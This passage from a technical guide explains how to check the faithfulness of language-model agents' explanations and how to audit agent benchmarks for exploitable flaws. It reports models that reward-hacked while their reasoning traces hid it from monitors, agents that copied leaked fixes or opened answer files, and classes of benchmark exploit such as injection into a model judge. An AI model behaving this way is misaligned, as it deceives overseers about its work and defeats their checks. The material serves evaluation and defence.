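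Achara and colleagues then reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR had linked to the attribute and increased the influence of those linked to the task. In the hair experiment, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 21% to 75% with one network and from 17% to 38% with the other. When they made the same adjustments in random places, the accuracies averaged 21% and 27%, so the location mattered. On the X-rays, one network improved slightly and the other became slightly worse.

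This is better evidence than a few persuasive maps, since OSCAR's result changed when the training data did and led to a correction that worked in at least some cases. The result does not contradict Clark and colleagues, who examined other attribution methods and did not subtract a baseline. OSCAR mostly used Grad-CAM, which had passed the random-weights test. OSCAR still depends on the quality of the underlying maps, and it needs labels for the suspected attribute and aligned images, where the same region shows roughly the same thing. In these experiments, accuracy by group had already exposed the problem using those labels, and OSCAR also showed where in the image to look.

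## Checking explanations that language models write

Agents built on language models can explain themselves in words. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text the agent writes before it acts. A self-explanation is the account it gives afterwards, usually because somebody asked. A second model may also describe the agent, using either a record of the agent's behaviour or its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. Any of these texts can look odd even when the agent is working well, or read smoothly and still be wrong.

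| Text | How it can be odd but harmless | How it can be fluent but false |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Training rewarded only the final answer, so the wording drifted away from ordinary language | The trace leaves out a cue that changed the answer |
| Self-explanation | The agent had sound grounds but describes them badly | The agent gives a reason that people would accept, whatever led to the decision |
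| Second model's description of behaviour | The second model misunderstands an agent that is working well | The second model assumes that the action was sensible and supplies a reason |
| Second model's description of activations | Invented details surround a correct theme | The text identifies the activation but is wrong about its role in the decision |

### The hint test

The most common test of a reasoning trace adds a cue to the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it:

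1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these traces that acknowledge the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured it for 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and several types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also judged the traces with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three language models for the unclear cases.

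| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
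| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The rate for the professor hint is 54% or 97%, depending on the judge. The keyword search counts any trace that mentions the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young reports that Chen and colleagues, who tested the same six types of hint in 2025, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A published rate is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular agent will treat a particular cue.

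Someone who reads only the agent's final answers would miss most of what the traces reveal. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that this mismatch was most common for the hint about an earlier conversation (72.2%) and least common for the professor hint (38.7%).

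The test needs a control for chance, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that even removing a comma can change the output. Suppose a hint changes 30 out of 100 answers to the hinted option, and 15 of those 30 traces mention the hint, a rate of 50%. If asking the original question again without the hint changes 5 answers to that option, the hint probably caused only about 25 of the changes, and the rate is closer to 15 out of 25, or 60%.

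*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a reasoning trace can be faithful even if it omits the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider option C and generate an argument that produces its answer. The trace would then include that argument but not what prompted it. The omission still matters for diagnosis, because a reader would not learn that the agent answers differently when the hint is there.

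Even when nobody has added a hint, traces can also fail to show which answer the model will give. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict whether Gemma 27B would recommend honesty or deception from reasoning that was cut off before it revealed the answer. Gemini correctly identified about 97% of the traces that led to honest recommendations, but only about 53% of those that led to deceptive ones.

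### Asking the agent afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the cue inside the reasoning trace. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that normally include Einstein over 99% of the time. They began the trace with an instruction to leave Einstein out and gave either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name). They then asked the model why he was missing.

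| Model | Lists that still had the expected item (extreme / plausible reason) | Self-explanations that gave the inserted reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

The inserted text clearly affected the lists, but the models usually explained them with other reasons, such as a wish to cover different fields. Some of the rates may be too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have counted lists that still included the item. Without those lists, DeepSeek-R1's rate could be as high as 63% for plausible reasons, though only 7% for extreme ones. The models might also describe their own reasoning more accurately than an inserted sentence. Some systems delete the earlier trace between turns, so anyone who repeats the test should check that it is still in the agent's context when they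 ask for an explanation.

There is also evidence in favour of self-explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests tell us less and less about the strongest models, because hints mislead those models less often. They measured instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For instance, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

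(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 30%, because the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information that an outsider would not have.

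But 5 to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. So a model's explanations can be informative on average even if the one for the decision under investigation is wrong.

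For a single decision, one can ask the agent which small edit to the input would change its answer, then make that edit and run the agent again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better at this, gaining about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. However, size made almost no difference in Young's hint tests, and Mayne and colleagues found a clear benefit from size only among smaller models, so a larger model's explanations still need testing.

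### Illegible, invalid and corrupted reasoning

Some reasoning traces are hard for anyone to follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes a GPT-5 passage that includes the phrases "forging above" and "Ear illusions" before turning to "final code steps". The paper also cites Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from models' traces considerably reduced performance, so the passages were apparently useful to the models.

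Sullivan and Koller trace this to how developers train reasoning models. Write x for the question, z for the trace and y for the correct answer. When training rewards only correct answers, the expected reward on a question is the probability of answering correctly:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Any wording z that leads to y earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't keep z close to ordinary language. Training on worked solutions does, because the model has to reproduce their wording.

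Sullivan and Koller compared reward training with training on worked solutions, using school mathematics problems and small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. To measure legibility, they had other models predict the final answer from part of the trace. For Llama and Gemma, traces were less legible after reward training, even when accuracy was similar. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, legibility barely differed. They conclude that the wording drifts when a model has to find new ways to solve problems. They also found that Llama and Gemma models from separate reward-training runs were worse at reading each other's traces, so a similar model may not be a good interpreter.

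Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting this drift limits the reward a model can earn, but the theorem does not show that successful reasoning has to become unreadable. Their measure of drift compares both the reasoning and the answers with what people would write. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that was always right would have infinite drift even if it wrote perfect English.

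Larger models can be accurate without writing legible reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models parts of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness. The relationship is loose, though. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for helpfulness.

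A model can learn from reasoning traces that are wrong or unrelated to the problem. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch on problems whose reasoning steps a program could check. Some models learned from correct traces and others from traces unrelated to the problem. Both groups performed about equally well, but the models trained on unrelated traces did better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. *Position* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which fine-tuning on incorrect traces with correct solutions worked better than fine-tuning on correct traces.

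A correct answer can also follow faulty steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% for problems with 15 operations to 31.6% for problems with 23. Irrelevant steps don't necessarily indicate a fault, because a model can learn to write them from its training data. In the same paper, a model trained on traces with unnecessary steps wrote such steps in 60% of 15-operation problems, compared with 0.1% for a model trained on traces without them.

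How orderly an explanation reads is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent performs. Readers' impressions also can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Participants in the study *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) rated traces generated by an algorithm as easier to follow and more faithful than DeepSeek-R1's, although they had no way of observing faithfulness.

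Traces can still affect what an agent does. Inserting one sentence changed most of the lists in Hao and colleagues' experiment. To test whether an agent depends on an odd passage, one can delete it or replace it with neutral text of the same length, let the agent continue from there, and compare its success rate over many runs with the rate for the unaltered trace. If success falls, the agent depends on the passage. If it doesn't, the passage may be padding, or other parts of the trace may serve the same function.

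### Training on a true and a misspecified reward

Reading a reasoning trace for signs of reward hacking works only if the trace reflects what training rewarded. Yan and Hewitt tested this in October 2026, in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by training pairs of models from the same starting point. One model in each pair received a true reward, which matched the request in the prompt, and the other received a misspecified reward, which favoured something else. Both saw the same prompts, so neither could repeat a hint from the prompt in its trace.

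A separate language model, the monitor, read the prompt, the intended task and the reasoning trace, but not the output. It judged whether the model that wrote the trace was pursuing the task or something else. The score in the table is the share of traces from misspecified-reward models that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of traces from true-reward models that it left unflagged. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25 on average.

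| Task in the prompt | What the misspecified reward favoured | Outputs that hacked the reward, by model | Monitor's score, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Rate two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the response by Gemini to the one by Claude | 93 to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Write code that passes all tests | Passing some tests and failing at least one | 59 to 67% | 0.01 to 0.26 |

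On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that hacked the reward. In some traces, the model discussed how to stay within the word limit, then wrote an answer three times that long. On the rating task, the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor did only slightly better, and no better on the rating task, because the traces lacked the information it needed.

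When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. This suggests that the models didn't write misleading traces because the reward contradicted the prompt.

As a remedy, they then gave a language model a sample of outputs with their rewards, had it describe what the reward seemed to favour, and trained new models with that description in half of the prompts. The monitor then flagged 85% of hacking outputs instead of 18%, and the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The models still hacked the reward in 79% of cases, compared with 87% before, and the monitor raised more false alarms about models trained on the true reward. The remedy also requires retraining the agent, but having a language model describe the reward may be useful by itself, because comparing high-scoring and low-scoring outputs can suggest what the metric rewards.

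The experiment used extreme rewards, and anyone who counted the words in the output would have caught the first hack at once. But the experiment is still strong evidence that a model may be reward hacking even when its trace shows no sign of it.

### Descriptions of the agent's internal states

Natural language autoencoders describe the agent's activations in words, without relying on what the agent writes. They use two modified copies of the agent's model. The verbaliser takes an activation h, a vector from one layer of the network, and writes a short description. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

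*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a description can allow an activation to be reconstructed without being true. For example, a description might list apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and then claim that the model is looking for a gentle way to break bad news. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor. If someone replaced the claim with a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

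Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2026, deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims about the input text worsened it more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims on a related topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that even a false claim can improve the score if it is close to the topic. They did not test claims about the model's reasons. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

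Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reward to consider all the activations that fit a description. This slowed the growth of invented details and writing defects during training. The new reward still measures how well the text fits the activation, so the activation's role in the decision must be tested separately.

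One such test is to edit the description. When Claude was writing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions of the description into vectors and added the difference to the activation. The next line ended in "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme.

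A description such as "the model believes that this is a test" is harder to test, because an activation that merely responds to artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way in many experiments. Researchers who audit models with planted objectives can compare a description with the objective they planted, but nobody has a known objective to compare against for a deployed agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims, and checking them by other methods.

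### Language models that explain other agents

Some developers use a language model to explain another kind of agent's actions to operators. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this with an agent that estimates electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each received the agent's estimates, latest reading and action, and wrote a sentence explaining the action.

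The researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten hours, which shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations mentioned a possible error in the readings. One described the agent's action as a "routine response" to rising demand. That explanation may well have been faithful to the decision, since the agent did respond to the reading it received, but it did not warn operators that the reading was wrong.

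For each language model, Raval and colleagues also picked 20 cases in which the agent adjusted generation in the wrong direction, although its planner had ranked an action in the opposite direction higher. The language models wrote justifications for the wrong action in 80 to 95% of these cases.

These results come from small samples and older models, and the prompt encouraged the failures. The researchers asked the models why the agent had chosen the action, which implies there was a good reason, and told them to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. The false readings were only slightly larger than the agent's usual error of about 403 megawatts. The researchers did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught those readings. The study shows that this arrangement can fail, but not how often it would fail with a neutral prompt.

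One check, based on the same idea as the random-weights test for attribution maps, is to give the explainer the same record with the opposite action. If it justifies both actions equally well, its explanations reveal little about why the agent chose the action it did.

### Tracing an action to the agent's context and memory

An agent's context includes everything it has read and written so far in a task, such as the user's request, results from tools and notes retrieved from memory. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures which of these items made an action more likely. In one case, a customer asks about a delayed delivery and the agent issues a refund. The paper traces the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had received high scores.

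Their method replays the items C₁, C₂, … in order and calculates the probability of the action a after each one. The gain from item i is

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the probability of a refund is 0.02 after the customer's question, 0.03 after the agent looks up the order, and 0.60 after it retrieves the memory. The gain is log(0.03/0.02) = 0.4 for the order record and log(0.60/0.03) = 3.0 for the memory.

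The method then scores each sentence in the important items by adding two numbers. The first is how much the log probability falls when the sentence is removed, and the second is how much it changes when the sentence is the only context. For example, if removing a sentence about high scores lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.05, the first number is 2.5. If keeping only that sentence lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.30, the second number is −0.7, and the score is 1.8.

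In another case, a financial adviser told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method gave the highest score to an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself. These examples are persuasive, but Qian and colleagues built only eight cases, all with the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The order of the items also affects the result. If two memories contain the same information, the earlier one may get all the credit. If the agent writes "I will issue a refund" just before doing so, that sentence may get a large gain and obscure the memory that led to it. It then makes sense to repeat the calculation with that sentence as the action to explain. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers do not offer.

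An intervention can check the result without those probabilities. Suppose the agent says it issued the refund to compensate for the delay. One can run the same request 20 times with the memory in place and 20 times with it deleted. If the agent issues 17 refunds with the memory and 2 without it, its explanation left out a major cause. Whether the agent was right to rely on the memory depends on what the high scores measured.

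## Checking whether the score can be earned without doing the task

If an explanation still looks odd after passing the faithfulness checks, the next thing to check is the metric. A coding agent whose explanations point to a test file instead of the bug may be reading the expected answers there. One can test for this kind of problem by running agents that cannot do the task, listing what the scoring code accepts without verifying, reading some of the successful runs, and having an independent grader rescore a sample. These checks look for points the agent did not earn, so they won't find a metric that is wrongly defined but correctly implemented.

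### Agents that are unable to do the task

A do-nothing agent submits an empty answer, presses no buttons or, if it is a classifier, always gives the most common label. If 95% of the patients in a test set are healthy, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate. A trained classifier with 96% accuracy may have learned very little, so odd attribution maps would not be surprising.

Agent benchmarks can also award points to agents that haven't done the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. In some tasks, the agent should leave the records unchanged, for example because the rules forbid the refund a customer wants. If the grader only checks that the records are unchanged, an empty response passes.

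An agent that picks answers at random should get about 25% right on 200 questions with four options each, and usually between 19% and 31%. If this random agent scores much higher, that suggests a fault in the scoring code. Some games also give points for surviving or for hitting things by accident, so a trained agent's score is hard to interpret without knowing what random play scores.

A partial-input agent sees only part of what the task requires, such as the answer options without the question. If it gets 45% of the four-option questions right, the options contain clues to the answers. Perhaps the correct option tends to be longer than the others.

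This check works well with attribution maps because one can train a new agent on only the highlighted part of the input. If the new agent scores nearly as well as the original, that part is enough to earn the score. If it does no better than chance, the original agent must be using something else, perhaps in combination with the highlighted part. A high score does not show whether the highlighted part is a shortcut or a valid but unfamiliar correlation, or whether the original agent uses it, because the new agent learned separately.

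Language models may have memorized the missing part of the input from their training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced details of the description and of the developers' fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes. GPT-5 had seen the fixes and could have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks.

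GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter with a particular name, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace mentioned roughly which later version of the software had introduced that parameter. This detail probably indicated where the answer came from, although it might look irrelevant to someone comparing the trace with the description. Problems that nobody can solve from the information given are therefore useful as traps, because an agent that solves several of them has probably seen the answers.

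### What the scoring code trusts

The next step is to list everything the scoring code relies on, such as test files, logs, reference answers and the agent's own report of what it did, and to mark each item the agent can read or change.

*Establishing Best Practices* introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which distinguishes two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent succeeds at the task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. If an agent can repair a bug by copying the developers' fix, the benchmark lacks task validity, because the agent can succeed without showing that it can repair bugs. A benchmark has outcome validity if the grader reports a success exactly when the agent has succeeded. It lacks outcome validity if its tests are so weak that a wrong fix passes.

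The paper applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Besides the empty responses in τ-bench, it found that SWE-bench Verified had too few test cases. Such faults can raise or lower a score by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that should score 20% might score 40%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the search for such faults. They sorted known cases of reward hacking into eight classes of flaw and built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and scores an agent, then looks for flaws of each class, and finally builds an exploit meant to get the highest score without solving any task. The exploit must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to an agent under test.

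The last column of the table suggests how each flaw might show up in an explanation.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | What an odd explanation might point to |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | Files or processes that only the grader uses |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions | An answer file, a project's later history or a public web page |
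| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs material that the agent supplied | Parts of the output that the task does not need |
| Injection into a model judge | Text in the answer can influence a language model that grades it | Sentences addressed to the judge |
| Weak string matching | Certain words are enough for a pass | Keywords, whatever the answer says about them |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | A minor property of the result |
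| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes reports that the agent can alter | Test reports or logs |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that it does not need | System settings or network connections |

Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (work at a command line), WebArena (websites) and OSWorld (desktop software). BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a task. On the other, AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, it could pass all the tasks in one part but scored below 90% overall.

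The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how much they distort its score. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score meaningless. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in an environment that the agent's submission can modify, and the grader accepts whatever results come out of it. When time is short, it therefore makes sense to start with the scoring code that all tasks share.

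Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, the original exploits almost always failed, but a second BenchJack search found new ones, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On those four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), up to three rounds of repair reduced the share from nearly all tasks to under 10%, and to zero for WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first repair. Wang and colleagues blame designs that small code changes can't fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

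A result of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but a more capable auditor might find one. Such an audit is still worth running before spending weeks on other explanations, and again after every repair.

### Whether this agent used the flaw

A benchmark can be exploitable even if a given agent did not exploit it. BenchJack could read the scoring code and was instructed to look for a way around the task, whereas an agent under test usually sees only the task. Some agents do find such flaws by themselves. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the reward in more than 30% of runs. Determining whether any other agent did so requires checking the records of its runs.

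Users discovered that IQuest-Coder-V1 had copied some of its solutions because its developer, IQuestLab, had published such records. IQuestLab released this family of coding models on 1 January 2026 and reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), the test had used outdated copies of the software projects, which still contained changes that developers had made after the bug report, including the fixes. Wang and colleagues put the copied solutions at roughly a quarter of the model's correct answers. A commenter on the programming forum Hacker News said the researchers would have noticed the copying if they had looked at a single output.

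IQuestLab repeated the test in the official environment. Its information page for the model, *IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Instruct*, now gives a score of 76.2% and links to a clarification. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same score.

The score fell by less than the number of copied solutions. A score of 81.4% is 407 of 500 problems, and a quarter of those is about 102. Counting all of them as failures would leave 305, or 61%, but the model solved 381 in the repeated test. If both figures are right and the other problems came out as before, the model solved about three quarters of the copied problems when it could not copy. An agent may exploit a flaw on a task that it could have done anyway.

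SWE-bench's maintainers had encountered the same leak earlier. In another Hacker News discussion, one of them wrote that it had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. A commenter pointed out that this claim was based on a quick search and that the team had no automatic way to check old runs. Other team members had read many runs and said that only recent models had started using the leak. A benchmark that was sound for older agents may therefore need checking again when newer ones are tested. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and to a lesser extent in SWE-bench Multilingual.

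Reading every run is often impractical, so it helps to start with successes that involved hardly any exploration, successes on nearly impossible tasks, and answers that closely resemble the reference solution. Superconductor, a company that tests coding agents on its own software, noticed one such answer in a routine audit and found from the log that the agent had searched the project's online records and copied the original fix. One can also search the logs for access to particular files. Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, reports that the language model GLM-5.2 opened local answer files on 103 tasks, and on none after the testers added controls.

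These searches should cover the agent's actions as well as its reasoning trace, because Yan and Hewitt's models often hacked the reward without any sign of it in their traces.

An agent may open an answer file without depending on it. Suppose an agent's context attribution gives most weight to a file of expected results meant only for the grader. One can put wrong values in the agent's copy, leave the grader's copy unchanged, and rerun the agent. If its answers follow the wrong values, the explanation was faithful and the agent was exploiting a leak. If its answers stay correct, it may have read the file without needing it, or noticed that the values were wrong.

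Another option is to compare scores before and after closing the leak. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this for SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. It removed each project's history before the agent started, restored it for scoring, and blocked the network except for downloads of software packages. A drop in the score is hard to interpret, because programmers also use history and the web for legitimate reasons. Cursor prefers tests built from private projects, where agents can keep these tools. With public projects, deleting only the changes made after the bug report avoids part of the problem, because the agent can still use the earlier history.

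### Grading again

An independent grader should share no code with the original grader, use material the agent could not access, and not know the original verdict. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science, builds this kind of check into its experiment. One agent tries to improve the result, a separate agent scores it on hidden data with a standard program, and a third inspects every run for attempts to game the evaluation. The researchers compared the third agent's judgements with people's before relying on it. Their pilot study, which had none of these protections, revealed the loopholes that the current design closes.

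The grader needs to see both the agent's answer and how the agent got it. The fixes that IQuest-Coder copied were the developers' own, so a reviewer who saw only the code would have approved them.

Regrading should also include failures, because graders reject good work too. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

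| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that a correct solution does not need | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so many correct solutions failed. Wang and colleagues say this audit found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI reported tests that correct solutions could fail.

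The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a model often failed. If all the others are sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, or 16%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. If nobody could pass the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for honest improvement.

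OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public problems. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 problems. Coding agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken (27% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per problem, judged 249 to be broken (34%). The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

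The best model had passed 80.3% of the problems, or 587. By the agents' count, only 531 problems were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken ones. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 105. Some of these passes may be genuine, since a model can guess a function name that the tests require. But a score above the share of sound problems is a warning sign, and it is visible without reading any runs.

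### Recomputing a score from a sample

Suppose a coding agent attempts 500 tasks and the automatic checker passes 400, a score of 80%. The agent's explanations sometimes point to files that the task does not mention. Regrading everything would take too long, so reviewers regrade separate random samples of the passes and failures.

| Checker's verdict | Tasks | Regraded | Genuine successes found |
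|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 400 | 80 | 64 |
| Fail | 100 | 40 | 6 |

Of the 16 passes that were not genuine, 12 relied on an exploit and 4 were wrong solutions that weak tests had let through. The 6 successes among the failures were correct solutions that the tests had rejected. Weighting each sample by the share of tasks it stands for gives the corrected score:

0.80 × 64/80 + 0.20 × 6/40 = 0.64 + 0.03 = 0.67

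The metric gap is therefore about 13 percentage points. Exploits added 12 and weak tests added 4, while overly strict tests took away 3.

A different sample would have given a somewhat different result. For each group, let W be its share of all tasks, N the number of tasks in it, n the number regraded and p the share of genuine successes in the sample. The standard error is approximately

SE = √( Σ W² · (1 − n/N) · p(1 − p)/n )

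The factor 1 − n/N shrinks to zero as the reviewers regrade the whole group. Here the passes contribute 0.00102 to the sum and the failures 0.00008, so the standard error is 0.033. A 95% interval is about 0.67 ± 0.065, or 60% to 74%, which is well below the original 80%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the passes, so regrading more of them helps most. Regrading 200 passes instead of 80 would narrow the interval to about ± 0.036 if the proportions stayed the same.

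This interval applies only to these 500 tasks, and only if the reviewers are right. If two reviewers disagreed about 5 of the 80 passes, their corrected scores would differ by 5 points, almost as much as the sampling error. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed by 7 points, so it makes sense to report both results when reviewers disagree.

The reviewers need random samples to estimate what share of passes are exploits. If they had picked 20 suspicious passes and found 15 exploits, they could not conclude that three quarters of all passes were exploits. They can still read every suspicious run, as long as they treat those runs as a separate group with its own weight in the estimate. Even if 60 randomly chosen passes contain no exploits, the true share could still be about 5%, or 20 of the 400.

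The 67% score counts every exploited run as a failure, and the sample suggests there were about 60 of them. Leaving those tasks out would give 335 successes in 440 tasks, or 76%, but this assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest. It may have used the exploit because those tasks were harder. It is better to close the leak and run all the tasks again, as IQuestLab did. If the agent then solved 36 of the 60 tasks and the other results stayed the same, its score would be 371 out of 500, or 74%.

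The reviewers can use the same sample to test whether the exploit accounts for the odd explanations. Suppose the explanations pointed to unexpected files in 20 of the 80 regraded passes, including 11 of the 12 exploited runs. The exploit probably accounts for those 11. In the other 9, where the reviewers found no exploit, the agent may have relied on a shortcut or on a valid but unfamiliar correlation, and closing the leak would not reveal which.

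## Checking whether the metric measures the intended outcome

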